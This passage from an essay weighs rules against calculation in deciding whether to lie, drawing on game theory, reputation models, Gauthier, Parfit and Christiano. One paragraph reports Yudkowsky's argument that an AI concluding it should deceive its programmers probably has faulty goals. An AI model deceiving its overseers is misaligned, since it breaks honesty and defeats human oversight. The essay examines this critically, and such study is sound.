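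Aumann's theory gives little support to recommending rules more generally. He says it describes how people behave and has "no normative implications", apart from cases where working out the best act is too much bother. In his main example, an experiment, one student proposes how to split 100 marks and another accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. Students often refused 20 marks. Aumann explains this by a rule, "don't let people kick you in the stomach", which serves people well where others will hear that they gave in. Nobody would hear in the experiment, so he advises the student to take the money. By the same reasoning, an adviser who was sure that a particular lie was safe and profitable should tell it, even if his habit of honesty usually served him well.

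A stronger reason for a flat rule is that the adviser may not know how bad his estimates are. To set the right threshold, he has to know how noisy they are, and he has to judge that with the same mind that made them. Suppose he thinks the noise is 5 when it is 10. He will tell every lie that he estimates above +5, and he will lose about 33 per hundred temptations instead of gaining 13. Or suppose he has the noise right but overrates every lie by 5 without realising it. The correct threshold is then +10, and by using +5 he loses 10, as if he had made no correction. In both cases he would have done better never to lie.

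Yudkowsky considers the objection that people could redo the calculation to account for their own corruption, and replies, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" He compares the problem to designing an AI whose goals are still unfinished. If the AI concludes that it should deceive its programmers, its goals are most likely faulty, so he would want it to shut down automatically, without first evaluating whether it should. He advises people to ask, before they are really tempted, whether they have become wiser than their ethics.

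Even so, Yudkowsky doubts he can endorse an injunction that holds in every possible case. He discusses Knut Haukelid, who boarded a Norwegian ferry in the Second World War to sink it with its cargo of heavy water, which Germany wanted for nuclear research. When a watchman found the saboteurs, Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo, and the watchman let them stay. Haukelid considered warning him but decided this might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky notes that Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway, but says he can't fault what Haukelid did. A rule that allows for such a case is not a flat rule, but it is still much stricter than a threshold of +5.

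### A rule somebody could use

Defenders of calculation can fairly ask critics who say that people misjudge their lies to propose a better standard. It would have to work in ordinary life without leaving an honest person at a constant disadvantage, and stating such a standard is harder than making the criticism.

The simplest proposal is to add a fixed penalty to every lie, on top of the risks already in the sum. The selection effect supports this, because even an adviser who has listed every risk he knows about should require the total to be more than just positive. But he can't work out how large the penalty should be without knowing how noisy his estimates are. Another proposal is to hold lies to a somewhat higher standard than other acts of similar importance, and to adjust the standard with experience. This is easy to use, but he will adjust the standard badly if clients who lose trust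 in him leave without saying why.

A better answer is probably a rule that depends on facts the adviser can't easily misjudge in his own favour. For example, he might resolve never to lie for his own benefit to someone who is relying on his word, and to consider lying only to prevent serious harm to somebody else. He knows whether he stands to gain and whether the client is relying on him, even if he has no idea whether the chance of discovery is 0.05 or 0.12. He could also apply this rule in the middle of a conversation, with three seconds to answer. Someone who tries to calculate that quickly will mostly go by whether the lie feels like a good idea, and that feeling is open to the same errors.

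Following the rule sometimes leaves people worse off. It forbids the engineer in the job interview to hide his obsession with the product, although he and the company would both have gained if he had. A defender of calculation will point to such losses, and a defender of the rule has to argue that they are smaller than the losses from the bad lies it prevents. They disagree about facts, and neither can settle the disagreement by reasoning alone.

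### The Bankman-Fried case

People who think calculation is dangerous often mention Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2023 a federal jury in New York convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. Prosecutors showed that he had told customers their deposits were safe while his trading firm, Alameda Research, was spending them. Kaplan put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

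Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work. At the sentencing, Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew what he was doing was wrong and had made a bad bet about his chances of getting caught. If both are right, he rejected such rules, trusted his own estimate of the risk, and got it badly wrong at other people's expense.

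But the case cannot show that calculation caused the lies. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating in the hope of a lighter sentence, and Bankman-Fried denied at trial that he had defrauded anyone. Even if she described his views accurately, he may have lied for the same reasons as other fraudsters, many of whom have never heard of expected utility. He may have feared losing the business, for example. And nobody has counted the people who share his views and do not commit fraud.

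His estimates may not have been the main problem either. Ellison also testified that he would be willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good. Someone with values like those could calculate correctly and still choose a gamble that would horrify most people, and warning him about noisy estimates would not stop him.

### Rule worship and the almanack

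Suppose the adviser adopts the rule because he calculates badly, and one day finds a lie that he is sure would do more good than the truth. Smart would call keeping the rule in that case "rule worship". His 1956 paper accepts that a rule which gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases is an excellent guide for anyone who is hurried or biased, but not for someone who has worked out the consequences and can trust his own impartiality.

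Smart uses Mill's almanack to argue against the defenders of rules. The real almanack always agrees with a full calculation, which is why nobody objects to relying on it. Smart asks us to imagine that the planets occasionally move irregularly, so that the almanack is right only 99 per cent of the time, while a long calculation from the original data is always right. It would be absurd for a navigator to follow the almanack after doing the long calculation and finding that the two disagreed.

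Smart adds that this changes if the navigator might have made a mistake in his calculation, and a small chance of a mistake is enough. Suppose he makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time, independently of whether the almanack is wrong. The almanack is right and he is wrong in 0.99 × 0.02, or 1.98 per cent of cases. He is right and the almanack is wrong in 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.98 per cent. So when the two disagree, the almanack is right about twice as often as he is, and he should follow it even though he is right 98 per cent of the time overall. He isn't worshipping the almanack if he does, because his disagreement with it is good evidence that he made a mistake.

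This is also a reply to Smart's joke that keeping a rule because doing so belongs to a class of generally useful acts is like picking a man to play cricket for Australia because all his brothers have played. His brothers would be irrelevant if the selectors had watched him bat for years, but they would be quite good evidence if the selectors had seen him for only five minutes in bad light. The adviser's view of a tempting lie is closer to the second case, though Smart can answer that it need not always be.

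If the navigator's error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, he is right in about ten of every eleven disagreements and should trust himself. So the defence from fallibility is very close to Smart's own position. Smart accepts that bias can be a reason to keep a rule even when one's own calculations favour breaking it. An opponent who follows the rule only because he makes errors has to accept that he should break it if the lie still looks better after he has properly allowed for them. They differ mostly over how often that happens, and Smart expects it to be rare.

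### Lyons's argument that the rule collapses

Smart borrows an argument about adding exceptions to a rule from Lyons's *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). Suppose the rule is "never lie to clients", but in circumstances C a lie does more good than the truth. The rule "never lie to clients except in C" then has better results in C and the same results everywhere else. Anyone who chooses rules by their results must therefore prefer it. Repeating this step for every other useful exception produces a rule that permits exactly the lies calculation would justify.

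Smart's paper contains a shorter version. Some defenders of rules allowed people to decide by consequences when two rules conflict. Smart argues that if "do whatever has the best results" is one of the rules, it will conflict with the rule against lying every time a lie would do more good, and each time the person will have to decide by consequences.

The argument works if everybody follows each rule perfectly. But a real adviser who adopts the second rule has to recognise C, and he will sometimes see it where it isn't. The two rules then give different answers outside C, because he will tell some lies that he wrongly thinks fall under the exception. With the final exception, "except when a lie would do more good", he has to rely entirely on his own estimates. With noise of 5, that rule loses him 10 per hundred temptations if he takes those estimates at face value, while the crude rule loses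 him nothing. Each exception has to do enough good to outweigh the harm from its misuse and the trouble of learning it. An exception for murderers at the door probably passes that test, since few advisers will mistake a client for a murderer, but an exception for harmless lies to clients probably fails it.

Lyons's argument applied only to theories that judge rules by the results of following them. He distinguished these from theories that judge rules by the results of people accepting them, including the mistakes people make. Hooker's rule-consequentialism is a theory of the second kind, and it also counts the effects of other people knowing which exceptions someone accepts.

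For someone who keeps expected utility as his criterion, the reply justifies the rule only as a procedure. If a long record of checked predictions showed that his estimates were almost always accurate, and thinking took him no time, his own fallibility would give him no reason to tell the client the truth.

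## The case from reputation and repeated dealings

An adviser who judges his lies accurately may still do better by telling the truth, because he wants the client's business next month as well as today. He first put the loss from being caught at 100, without explaining the figure. Much of that loss must be lost trust, because a client who catches him will stop believing him, and he will lose whatever her belief would have earned him later. People who make this argument accept deciding by calculation, but think a complete calculation will usually favour honesty.

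### What the client's future trust is worth

Suppose her trust is worth v to the adviser each month. His discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that he gives to next month relative to this one. He gives the month after that a weight of δ², and so on, so her trust from next month onwards is worth

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv / (1 − δ)

A lie gains him g today. With probability p she discovers it, and from next month she never trusts him again. Honesty therefore pays when

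g ≤ p × δv / (1 − δ)

If v is 4 and δ is 25/26, her future trust is worth 25 × 4, or 100, the same as the loss from discovery he started with. The break-even value of p for a lie that gains him 10 is still 0.10. For the lie to break even at p = 0.05, her future trust would have to be worth 200, which, with v still at 4, requires a δ of 50/51.

If δ stands for the chance that the relationship survives another month, the adviser can expect 25 more months with this client when δ is 25/26 (about 0.96) and 50 more when it is 50/51 (about 0.98). The small difference in δ doubles the expected time remaining. An adviser close to retirement may have a low δ however patient he is.

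The same condition applies to a habit of lying. Suppose he can gain 10 each month by lying, with a 0.05 chance of discovery each time. If he always tells the truth, the relationship is worth 104 to him, counting this month. If he lies every month until she catches him, it is worth (4 + 10) / (1 − 0.95 × 25/26), or about 162. So an adviser who correctly finds that the first lie benefits him will find the same about the second, as long as nothing else has changed.

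The client might forgive him. If she came back after a year, he would lose only about 38, and p would have to reach 0.27 before honesty was the better choice. But admitting the truth may increase her trust. Reducing Suffering calls this countersignalling and gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has a prominent page describing its own mistakes, including a 2007 scandal over disguised self-promotion. Suppose "No, I haven't checked it" makes the client's trust worth an extra 0.2 a month, because she has more reason to believe him when he says "yes". The added trust is worth 0.2 × 25, or 5, the same amount he expected to gain from the lie.

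### The folk theorem

The argument so far assumes that the client trusts the adviser until she catches him lying. Whether she should depends on what she expects him to do. Suppose they play the earlier trust game repeatedly with no fixed end, every lie comes out, and she relies on him until he lies and never again after that. A lie gains him 10 now but loses him 40 in every later round, so he does at least as well by staying honest if δ is at least 0.2. She has no reason to change her behaviour either, since she gains 40 by relying on an honest adviser and avoids a loss of 20 by staying away from a liar.

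The folk theorem generalises this example. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that in a two-player game with no fixed end, any outcome can be an equilibrium if both players are patient enough and each gets more on average than the lowest payoff the other can hold him to when he does his best in response. With more players the theorem needs a further condition. In the proof, everyone follows an agreed pattern until somebody departs from it, and the others then hold him to his lowest payoff for long enough to wipe out what he gained. Since punishing him may lower their own payoffs, the players also punish anyone who fails to punish. In the adviser's game punishment is simple, because staying away is the client's best response to someone she expects to lie.

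The theorem allows many equilibria besides honest dealing. The client may stay away in every round because she expects a lie, and he has no reason to be honest with someone who will stay away tomorrow whatever he does today. Or he may lie in every other round and tell the truth in the rest, while she relies on him throughout. He then averages 45, which is more than he would get by always being honest, and she averages 10. She accepts this because she expects him never to be honest again if she refuses. If both are patient, this is also an equilibrium. So the theorem shows that self-interested people can be honest for as long as they deal with each other, but something else, such as custom or law, has to explain why they settle on honesty.

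The client's threat to leave for good is also open to doubt. If she carries it out after a lie, she and the adviser each get 0 in every later round, although they could each get 40 by starting again. An adviser who expects her to notice this will be less afraid of being caught.

### When both know which dealing is the last

Suppose the adviser and the client know they will deal exactly ten times. In the tenth dealing he has no future trust to protect, so he would lie if she relied on him, and she will stay away. She will do so whatever he does in the ninth, so he has nothing to protect there either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first, so she never relies on him. The result would be the same with a thousand dealings.

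*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) studies a game in which two players choose simultaneously, in each round, whether to cooperate or "fink". In any one round, each does better by finking whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both fink. If the players know which round is the last and have no doubts about each other, they fink throughout. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson found this kind of result disturbing, because people in experiments often cooperate for a good while and do better for it.

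The paper then assumes that one player sees a slight chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. This gives an ordinary, self-interested player a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player. Once he finks when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, his opponent knows he is self-interested, and neither cooperates again. Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds in which either player finks has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the initial chance of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game.

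Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, and finking on a cooperator is worth 1.25 to the finker and −0.5 to the cooperator, as in the proportions of the adviser's table. If the doubt is 10 per cent, their formula rules out finking while more than 48 rounds remain, leaving aside equilibria that both players could improve on. A game of 1,000 rounds would therefore begin with at least 952 rounds of cooperation. The limit is loose. In one of their examples, it allows ten rounds of finking when there should be only one.

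An argument similar to the one for tit-for-tat works for the adviser's honesty. Suppose he will advise 100 clients in turn, every lie comes out, and each client hears how he treated the earlier ones. Each client starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that he is the sort of person who never lies. Otherwise, he cares only about his payoffs.

As in the one-off game, a client relies on the adviser if the chance of a truthful answer is at least one third. An adviser who is not honest by nature will lie to the last client, so she relies on him only if the chance that he is honest by nature is at least one third. For the client before her, a chance of one ninth is enough, because a dishonest adviser can tell her the truth a quarter of the time, which brings the total chance of a truthful answer up to one third. A truthful answer then raises the chance that he is honest by nature from one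 ninth to one third, which is just enough for the last client. The required chance falls to 1/27 for the client before that, and to 1/243, which is less than 1 per cent, for the fifth from the end. So there is an equilibrium in which even a dishonest adviser tells the truth to the first 95 clients, and may start lying only with the last five. With 1,000 clients, he would tell the truth to the first 995.

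In the prisoners' dilemma, the doubt can be even more indirect. Suppose the second player knows that the first is not a tit-for-tat player, but the first isn't sure that she knows. Kreps and colleagues show that he will still cooperate until near the end, hoping to deceive her, and that she will pretend to be deceived because she profits from the cooperation too.

The content of the doubt matters, however. If the only doubt is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation, both defect throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Fudenberg and Maskin prove more generally that a theorist can support any outcome the folk theorem allows by choosing what the "irrational" player is like, however rare that player is. So the argument for honesty depends on the assumption that clients wonder whether the adviser is honest, rather than odd in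 some other way. This seems fair, since most of us know somebody who would not lie for a small gain, and few of us know anyone who follows an arbitrary rule about when to tell the truth.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in an experiment and report that it appears to predict behaviour well. Uncertainty about when the game ends can also prevent unravelling. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge. A number is common knowledge when both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. But the slight uncertainty about the number of rounds makes nearly every other outcome possible too, so the result has the same weakness as the folk theorem.

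### Building trust in order to spend it

A dishonest adviser who imitates an honest one may stop before the last few clients. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone deciding whether to trust an informant without knowing if he is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy. He cannot prove which he is by saying so, and becomes credible only by repeatedly giving her accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has reason to do this too, until he can gain more by using a lie to "cash in" on his reputation.

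Suppose an enemy advises a woman who is certain to discover any lie afterwards, and his credibility with her is worth 100 to him in later opportunities. He will tell her the truth when a lie would gain him 10 or 50, and lie when it would gain him 150. She will believe the lie because he has been honest for years. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the research on such advisers as showing that they typically build trust first and then exploit it, which destroys the trust.

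This makes it hard for the client to learn from his record. If she starts out thinking he is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and an enemy would never lie about anything worth less than 100, then a hundred accurate reports on smaller matters should not change her estimate. She learns something only when he tells the truth where an enemy might have lied. So a sensible client won't assume that he'll be honest about large matters because he was honest about small ones.

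Lies come to light in Sobel's model, but a false prediction might have been an honest mistake, which gives the informant an excuse. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extend his model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is imperfect, and find that they can manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever fully finding them out. Suppose an honest guru is right 80 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one is equally well informed but reverses one forecast in ten. The dishonest guru is still right 74 per cent of the time. If investors think each kind equally likely, one wrong forecast raises the chance that he is dishonest only from 50 to about 57 per cent. Our adviser would have the same excuse if he said "In my judgement it's sound", but not if he says "I checked it".

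Lies that seldom come out cause a similar problem. The adviser with 100 clients told the truth to most of them because one lie would expose him. Suppose instead that each lie has a 5 per cent chance of coming out. An adviser who lies every time then has a 36 per cent chance of giving 20 answers without being exposed. Suppose also that a client starts out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that he is honest and a 99 per cent chance that he lies every time. After 20 answers with no lie exposed, she should still put the chance that he is honest at less than 3 per cent. She would need 77 such answers before that chance reached one third.

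*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a seller who can erase bad records, and finds that an opportunistic seller becomes less likely to supply high quality as his good record gets longer. His reputation rises, but each further good entry adds less to it than the last one did. He also has more to lose as the record grows, but this mainly gives him a stronger incentive to erase bad entries.

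In most of these models, trust is a belief about what kind of person the adviser is. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) instead treats it as a level that rises and falls with his reports. Earlier work on reputations for quality had found cycles of building up trust, exploiting it, and building it up again. The adviser in this model gains nothing from such cycles, because he can switch between honesty and exploitation without penalty and his reward rises linearly with how often he lies. He can still be dishonest without them, so clients may not be able to spot a dishonest adviser by changes in his behaviour.

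### What a reputation for honesty can guarantee

Many models of reputation concern people known for doing one particular thing, such as always supplying high quality. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) consider a firm known for doing whatever it says it will do. Each period, the firm privately learns whether good work is currently cheap or expensive for it, announces what it intends to do, and then acts. Each customer buys only once. Customers hear the current announcement and know whether the firm kept its word in the past, but not what it promised or did then. An honest firm can promise whatever it likes but always keeps its word, while an opportunistic firm may break it.

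In their example, a trusted firm that does good work gets 1 when the work is cheap and −1 when it is expensive. A firm that does poor work gets 2 if it is trusted and 0 if it is not. Suppose good work is cheap three quarters of the time. A firm known for always doing good work may have to do it even when it is expensive, for an average of 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. If customers believe an honest firm, it can promise good work when the work is cheap and openly decline when it is expensive, for an average of 0.75. The adviser has a similar advantage if he can say "I haven't checked this one" and keep the client's trust.

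Under certain conditions, a patient firm gets at least about this much in every equilibrium. This result is much stronger than the folk theorem, since it rules out the equilibria in which customers never trust the firm. If a customer ignores a promise that she would act on if she believed it, she must think the firm is quite likely to break it. If the firm then keeps the promise, later customers have good reason to think better of the firm. This can happen only a limited number of times before customers start to believe the firm's promises, and a patient firm loses little by waiting. The wait is longer if customers initially think honest firms are rarer, but it doesn't depend on how patient the firm is.

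The guarantee holds only if customers are slightly unsure what the firm is able to do. If the firm can always do either good or poor work, there is an equilibrium in which customers take a promise of good work as a sign of dishonesty. The honest firm then always announces and does poor work, nobody trusts it, and it gets 0. Suppose instead there is a small chance that the firm can only do good work, perhaps because inspectors are visiting, and an equally small chance that it can only do poor work, perhaps because a contractor is ill. An honest firm will sometimes have to promise good work, so customers can no longer treat that promise as a sure sign of dishonesty. If each chance is 1 per cent, a patient firm in the example gets at least about 0.725.

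A promise about future work differs somewhat from a statement that one has checked a figure, but Fudenberg and colleagues extend the result to a seller who decides how hard to work, sees the product's quality, and then describes it. The guarantee holds if any level of effort might produce any level of quality, but can fail if effort determines quality exactly. The adviser's situation is closer to the first case, because checks may miss errors and unchecked figures are often right.

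The theorem concerns how well a firm does, whether it is honest or opportunistic. It does not imply that either kind of firm will tell the truth on a particular occasion when a lie would be profitable. It also assumes that later customers receive reliable evidence of whether the firm has kept its word, but our adviser expects most of his lies to stay hidden.

It also does not follow that having more honest people always increases cooperation. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) studies people who keep changing partners, such as a new supplier dealing with an established buyer. It rejects this claim as a general rule, and it also rejects the conclusion that honesty does harm. A self-interested newcomer never cooperates if he judges each choice by the worst partner he might have, however many partners are honest.

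### Lies that future trust does not prevent

The adviser's condition, g ≤ p × δv / (1 − δ), also shows when reputation fails to deter lying. If nobody could discover the lie, p is zero. If the client is a stranger whom he will never meet again, and who will tell nobody, v is zero. In a final dealing, δ is zero. In each case the right-hand side is zero, so any gain is enough to make lying worthwhile. Reputation can also fail when the gain is very large, even if future trust is worth a lot, so it may protect the client least when the most depends on his answer. Even if she were certain to catch him, trust worth 100 would not stop him from telling a lie worth 101.

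A defender of the argument can reply that the first three cases are rarer than they look. Suppose the lie could be exposed in five independent ways, such as by a colleague's remark or an old email, and each has a 1 per cent chance. The adviser may dismiss each one, but the chance that at least one of them exposes the lie is 4.9 per cent. Reducing Suffering points out that many people who thought they would never get caught were caught. Strangers often turn out to have friends in common, and a retired adviser may still want a reference. These are good reasons to use a higher p or v, but they do not help when he has already allowed for all of this and lying still has the higher expected utility.

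Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who tries to decide by consequences, gives a different reply in *Integrity for consequentialists*. Suppose Bob is considering treating Alice badly, and she has either a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of noticing. Christiano argues that if she notices, she should change her opinion of him about ten times as much in the 5 per cent case, which would largely cancel the advantage of being harder to catch.

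He gives three reasons. If Alice wants to discourage bad behaviour that she notices a tenth as often, she has to make the penalty ten times as large, though perhaps somewhat less if large penalties are disproportionately burdensome for her to impose. She also has about a tenth as much evidence of how Bob and people like him behave when they are unlikely to get caught, so each piece should count nearly ten times as much. And people are especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he will probably get away with it, because they think it reveals his real character.

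The adviser's sum needs only a doubling. If a loss of 100 at the break-even chance of 0.10 grows in proportion as discovery becomes rarer, it is 200 at 0.05, and

10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0

so he breaks even again. If this proportion held everywhere, he would gain nothing by choosing lies that are harder to detect.

The proportion probably does not hold everywhere. The client can take away only her own business, which is worth 100 to him. He would lose 200 only if other people heard about the lie and cared about it. If they also stopped trusting him, and everything he could lose came to 2,000, the proportion could hold down to a 0.005 chance of discovery, but below that the penalty could not rise any further. The client must also realise that the lie was hard to catch. If she discovered it by accident, she may assume that such lies usually come out and think no worse of him than of any other liar.

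Another difficulty with the first of the three reasons is that Alice has to be willing to impose the large penalty. Six years after writing the essay, Christiano said he had become more hesitant about retaliation and was mostly unwilling to harm people just because they had wronged him, unless they had agreed to such penalties beforehand. If many clients feel the same way, a liar has less to fear from deliberate punishment. But a client can stop trusting someone without being vengeful, so this objection leaves the other two reasons mostly intact.

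If a lie has no chance of being discovered, no penalty is large enough to deter the adviser, because he will never face it. Christiano regards this as a very special case, since others would have to see nothing of the adviser's behaviour and infer nothing about his character. Even then, Christiano would not lie whenever it benefited him, because he chooses as if everyone would know what kind of person makes that choice.

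## The case for a policy that others can predict

A lie damages the liar's reputation only if somebody finds out about it. But in the one-off trust game, the adviser missed out on 40 without lying, because the client foresaw a lie and stayed away. If people can often tell beforehand who would lie to them, someone disposed to lie loses business before he has said anything.

### How well clients have to read him

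The client in that game could predict the adviser perfectly. Suppose instead that clients judge whether an adviser is honest from his manner and what they know of him, and that they are right with probability q. Those who think he is honest rely on him, and the rest stay away. As before, he gets 40 from a client if he tells her the truth, 50 if he lies, and 0 if she stays away.

An adviser with an honest disposition tells the truth to everyone who relies on him. He gets 40 when a client reads him correctly and nothing when she doesn't, so he expects 40q. An adviser with a lying disposition gets business only from clients who misread him, so he expects 50(1 − q). Honesty is better when

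40q > 50(1 − q), or q > 5/9

which is about 0.56. If clients can only guess, q is a half, and the liar expects 25 against the honest adviser's 20. At 0.6 the honest adviser is ahead by 24 to 20, and at 0.9 by 36 to 5. Nobody discovers a lie in any of these cases.

The threshold is close to a half because the lie adds only 10 to a deal that is already worth 40. If it added 60, clients would have to be right more than five times in seven. The argument also works for a utilitarian adviser. In the case where the lie helped outsiders, it brought 90 in total and the truth brought 80, so the adviser does more good with an honest disposition once q exceeds 9/17, or about 0.53.

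A liar would do better still if he could seem honest, but he would have to fool most of his clients. If clients would recognise an adviser's honesty nine times in ten, he can expect 36 from being honest. To match that by lying, he would have to fool 72 per cent of them. Fooling half would take some skill, and he could expect only 25 from it.

Clients must also have reason to act on their impressions, and this depends on what share of advisers are honest. A client relies on an adviser if she thinks the chance of a truthful answer is above one third. With q at 0.6, a good impression persuades her only if at least a quarter of advisers are honest, and a bad one puts her off only if no more than about 43 per cent are. Above that figure she relies on everyone, and a liar gets 50 while an honest adviser gets 40. So the argument works only if there are enough liars to keep clients wary, unless clients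 are very good judges. With q at 0.9, they act on their impressions if between about 5 and 82 per cent of advisers are honest.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a large reward to take him home. He can't pay until they get there, so he has to promise. But he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he never does what he expects to be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. So he knows that he won't pay, the driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert.

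He would have got home if he had been willing to act against his own interests at the end of the journey. Adams (1989) reports Parfit's general lesson that it is often worse for people if they are never self-denying. For this reason, Parfit calls the theory that each of us should do what is best for himself "indirectly self-defeating".

Truthfulness alone would not save the traveller. He could truthfully say "I won't pay you", and she would still leave. He needs "I will pay you" to be true when he says it. The adviser in the trust game is in the same position, because the client wants to know how he will answer her later when she decides whether to rely on him.

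The driver doesn't have to be a perfect judge. Suppose he judges correctly with probability q, the rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller, and the reward costs the traveller 100. The traveller then expects 900q if he is the sort of person who pays and 1,000(1 − q) if he isn't. Being the sort who pays is better once q exceeds 10/19, or about 0.53.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) turns this into a general argument for keeping agreements. He is answering Hobbes's Foole, who doubts that it is rational to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him more, even if it was rational to make it. Gauthier compares straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who keep to fair arrangements with people they expect to do the same, even when they could gain by cheating. Otherwise, constrained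 maximisers act like straightforward maximisers, so that others cannot exploit them.

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out the argument for a prisoner's dilemma. Let c be what each person gets if both cooperate, and d the lower amount each gets if neither does. A straightforward maximiser can expect only d, because others see what he is and refuse to cooperate. A constrained maximiser gets c if the other person is also constrained, which has probability p, and d if not. She expects

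pc + (1 − p)d

which is more than d whenever p is above zero. If c is 40, d is 0 and one person in four is constrained, she expects 10 and he expects nothing.

This assumes that people are transparent, so that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Gauthier makes the weaker claim that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly reliably but not infallibly. A constrained maximiser then risks cooperating with someone who cheats her.

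Suppose two advisers who will never meet again agree to exchange accurate figures. If both do so, each gets 40. If only one cheats, he gets 50 and the other loses 20, and if both cheat, they get nothing. A straightforward maximiser always cheats, while a constrained adviser sends accurate figures only to someone he takes to be constrained. If each has a 90% chance of identifying the other's type correctly, a constrained adviser averages 35.1 against another constrained adviser and −2 against a straightforward maximiser. A straightforward maximiser averages 5 against a constrained adviser and nothing against another maximiser.

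| Chance of reading the other correctly | Share of constrained advisers above which constraint pays |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 83% |

Below about 0.58, constraint is not advantageous even if everyone else is constrained. Gauthier concludes that constrained maximisers can expect to do better if they are a significant proportion of the population and are reasonably able to recognise each other and to avoid mistaking straightforward maximisers for constrained ones.

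Critics have found several gaps in the argument. Mintoff points out that it compares only two dispositions, and a third might do better than either. He also discusses a problem that arises when two constrained maximisers meet. If each cooperates only when she expects the other to, each may wait for the other and neither will cooperate. Richmond Campbell's solution is to define the disposition partly by what a person does when she moves second and can see that the other has cooperated. The trust game avoids the problem because the adviser moves second. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) also notes that Gauthier doesn't specify how anyone would acquire such a disposition.

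Gauthier's argument also depends on people being unable to fake the disposition. Parfit (2001) observes that it would be best to appear trustworthy while remaining prudent, though he grants for the sake of argument that we are too translucent to deceive others in this way. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether the adviser should still tell the truth once the client has relied on him.

### Christiano's test

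In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano decides by consequences, but when he considers an act, he pretends that choosing it causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

Suppose a friend has told Christiano a secret and he is considering passing it on. He takes into account what he would have lost if she had known he would do so. In many cases she would never have told him, and he would have lost more than he can gain by talking. This reasoning is odd because she has already told him, yet he decides as if he did not know whether she would. In *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism*, Christiano (2013) had proposed a similar idea as a moral theory, which recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it.

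The test amounts to setting q at 1, whatever its real value. If the adviser imagines lying, he must also imagine that the client knew he would lie and stayed away, so the lie is worth 0. If he imagines telling the truth, she relies on him and he gets 40. The comparison leaves out the 50 he could get by lying to a client who trusts him completely, even if she is sitting in front of him.

### Whether the influences add up to 100 per cent

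Christiano knows that his choices do not change what people already expect of him. He says their expectations come from sources such as their experience of him and of similar people, his reputation, abstract reasoning about what he might do, and attempts to read his character. In some sense these influences must add up to 100 per cent, and he thinks basically all of them give him reasons for integrity.

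Some of the reasons are straightforward. What he does affects what people later think of him and of people like him, whom he wants to treat well. If a friend judges his character without bias, she is more likely to expect betrayal if he is someone who would betray her. Two other reasons are less familiar. People who think as he does will tend to make the same choices, and he wants them to be nice to him. Also, someone who reasons about what he will do is imperfectly simulating the reasoning he will use.

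Everything the client expects of the adviser has a cause, but some of those causes may not depend on what he is like. If 40 per cent of her confidence comes from honest advisers she dealt with earlier, that part would be the same even if he were a liar. Christiano might reply that the adviser probably resembles those earlier advisers, but the client has to worry about a liar who resembles honest people in every way she can see.

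In the adviser's case, Christiano's argument needs much less than 100 per cent. Suppose being a liar would reduce the adviser's chance of getting a client's trust by a fraction r. He would gain 50 from each client who relied on him if he lied, and 40 if he was honest, so honesty is better if r is more than one fifth. In general, if a lie gains an extra g, honesty is better when r is more than g/(40 + g). That threshold is one half if g is 40, and nine tenths if g is 360. So the pretence will usually give the right answer for lies with modest gains, told to people who have some insight into the speaker. It is least reliable for a very profitable lie told to a stranger who knows almost nothing about the speaker.

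Christiano is happy to accept a small loss if the best level of integrity for society is 100 per cent and the best level for him is slightly lower. He adds that a simple rule is easier to follow than a calculation of when he can get away with less. These reasons are sensible when the gap between the two levels is small, but much weaker for a lie that gains 360.

Christiano also says that some of his considerations matter only because he uses updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent using this theory follows the policy that would have looked best before he learned which situation he was in. Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects count, so an adviser who accepts it will ignore any resemblance between his own reasoning and the client's prediction of it. Christiano also limits the pretence. If he and a partner were trying to think of the same number between 1 and 20, he wouldn't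 assume that choosing 17 would make his partner know that he had.

### The lies he still permits

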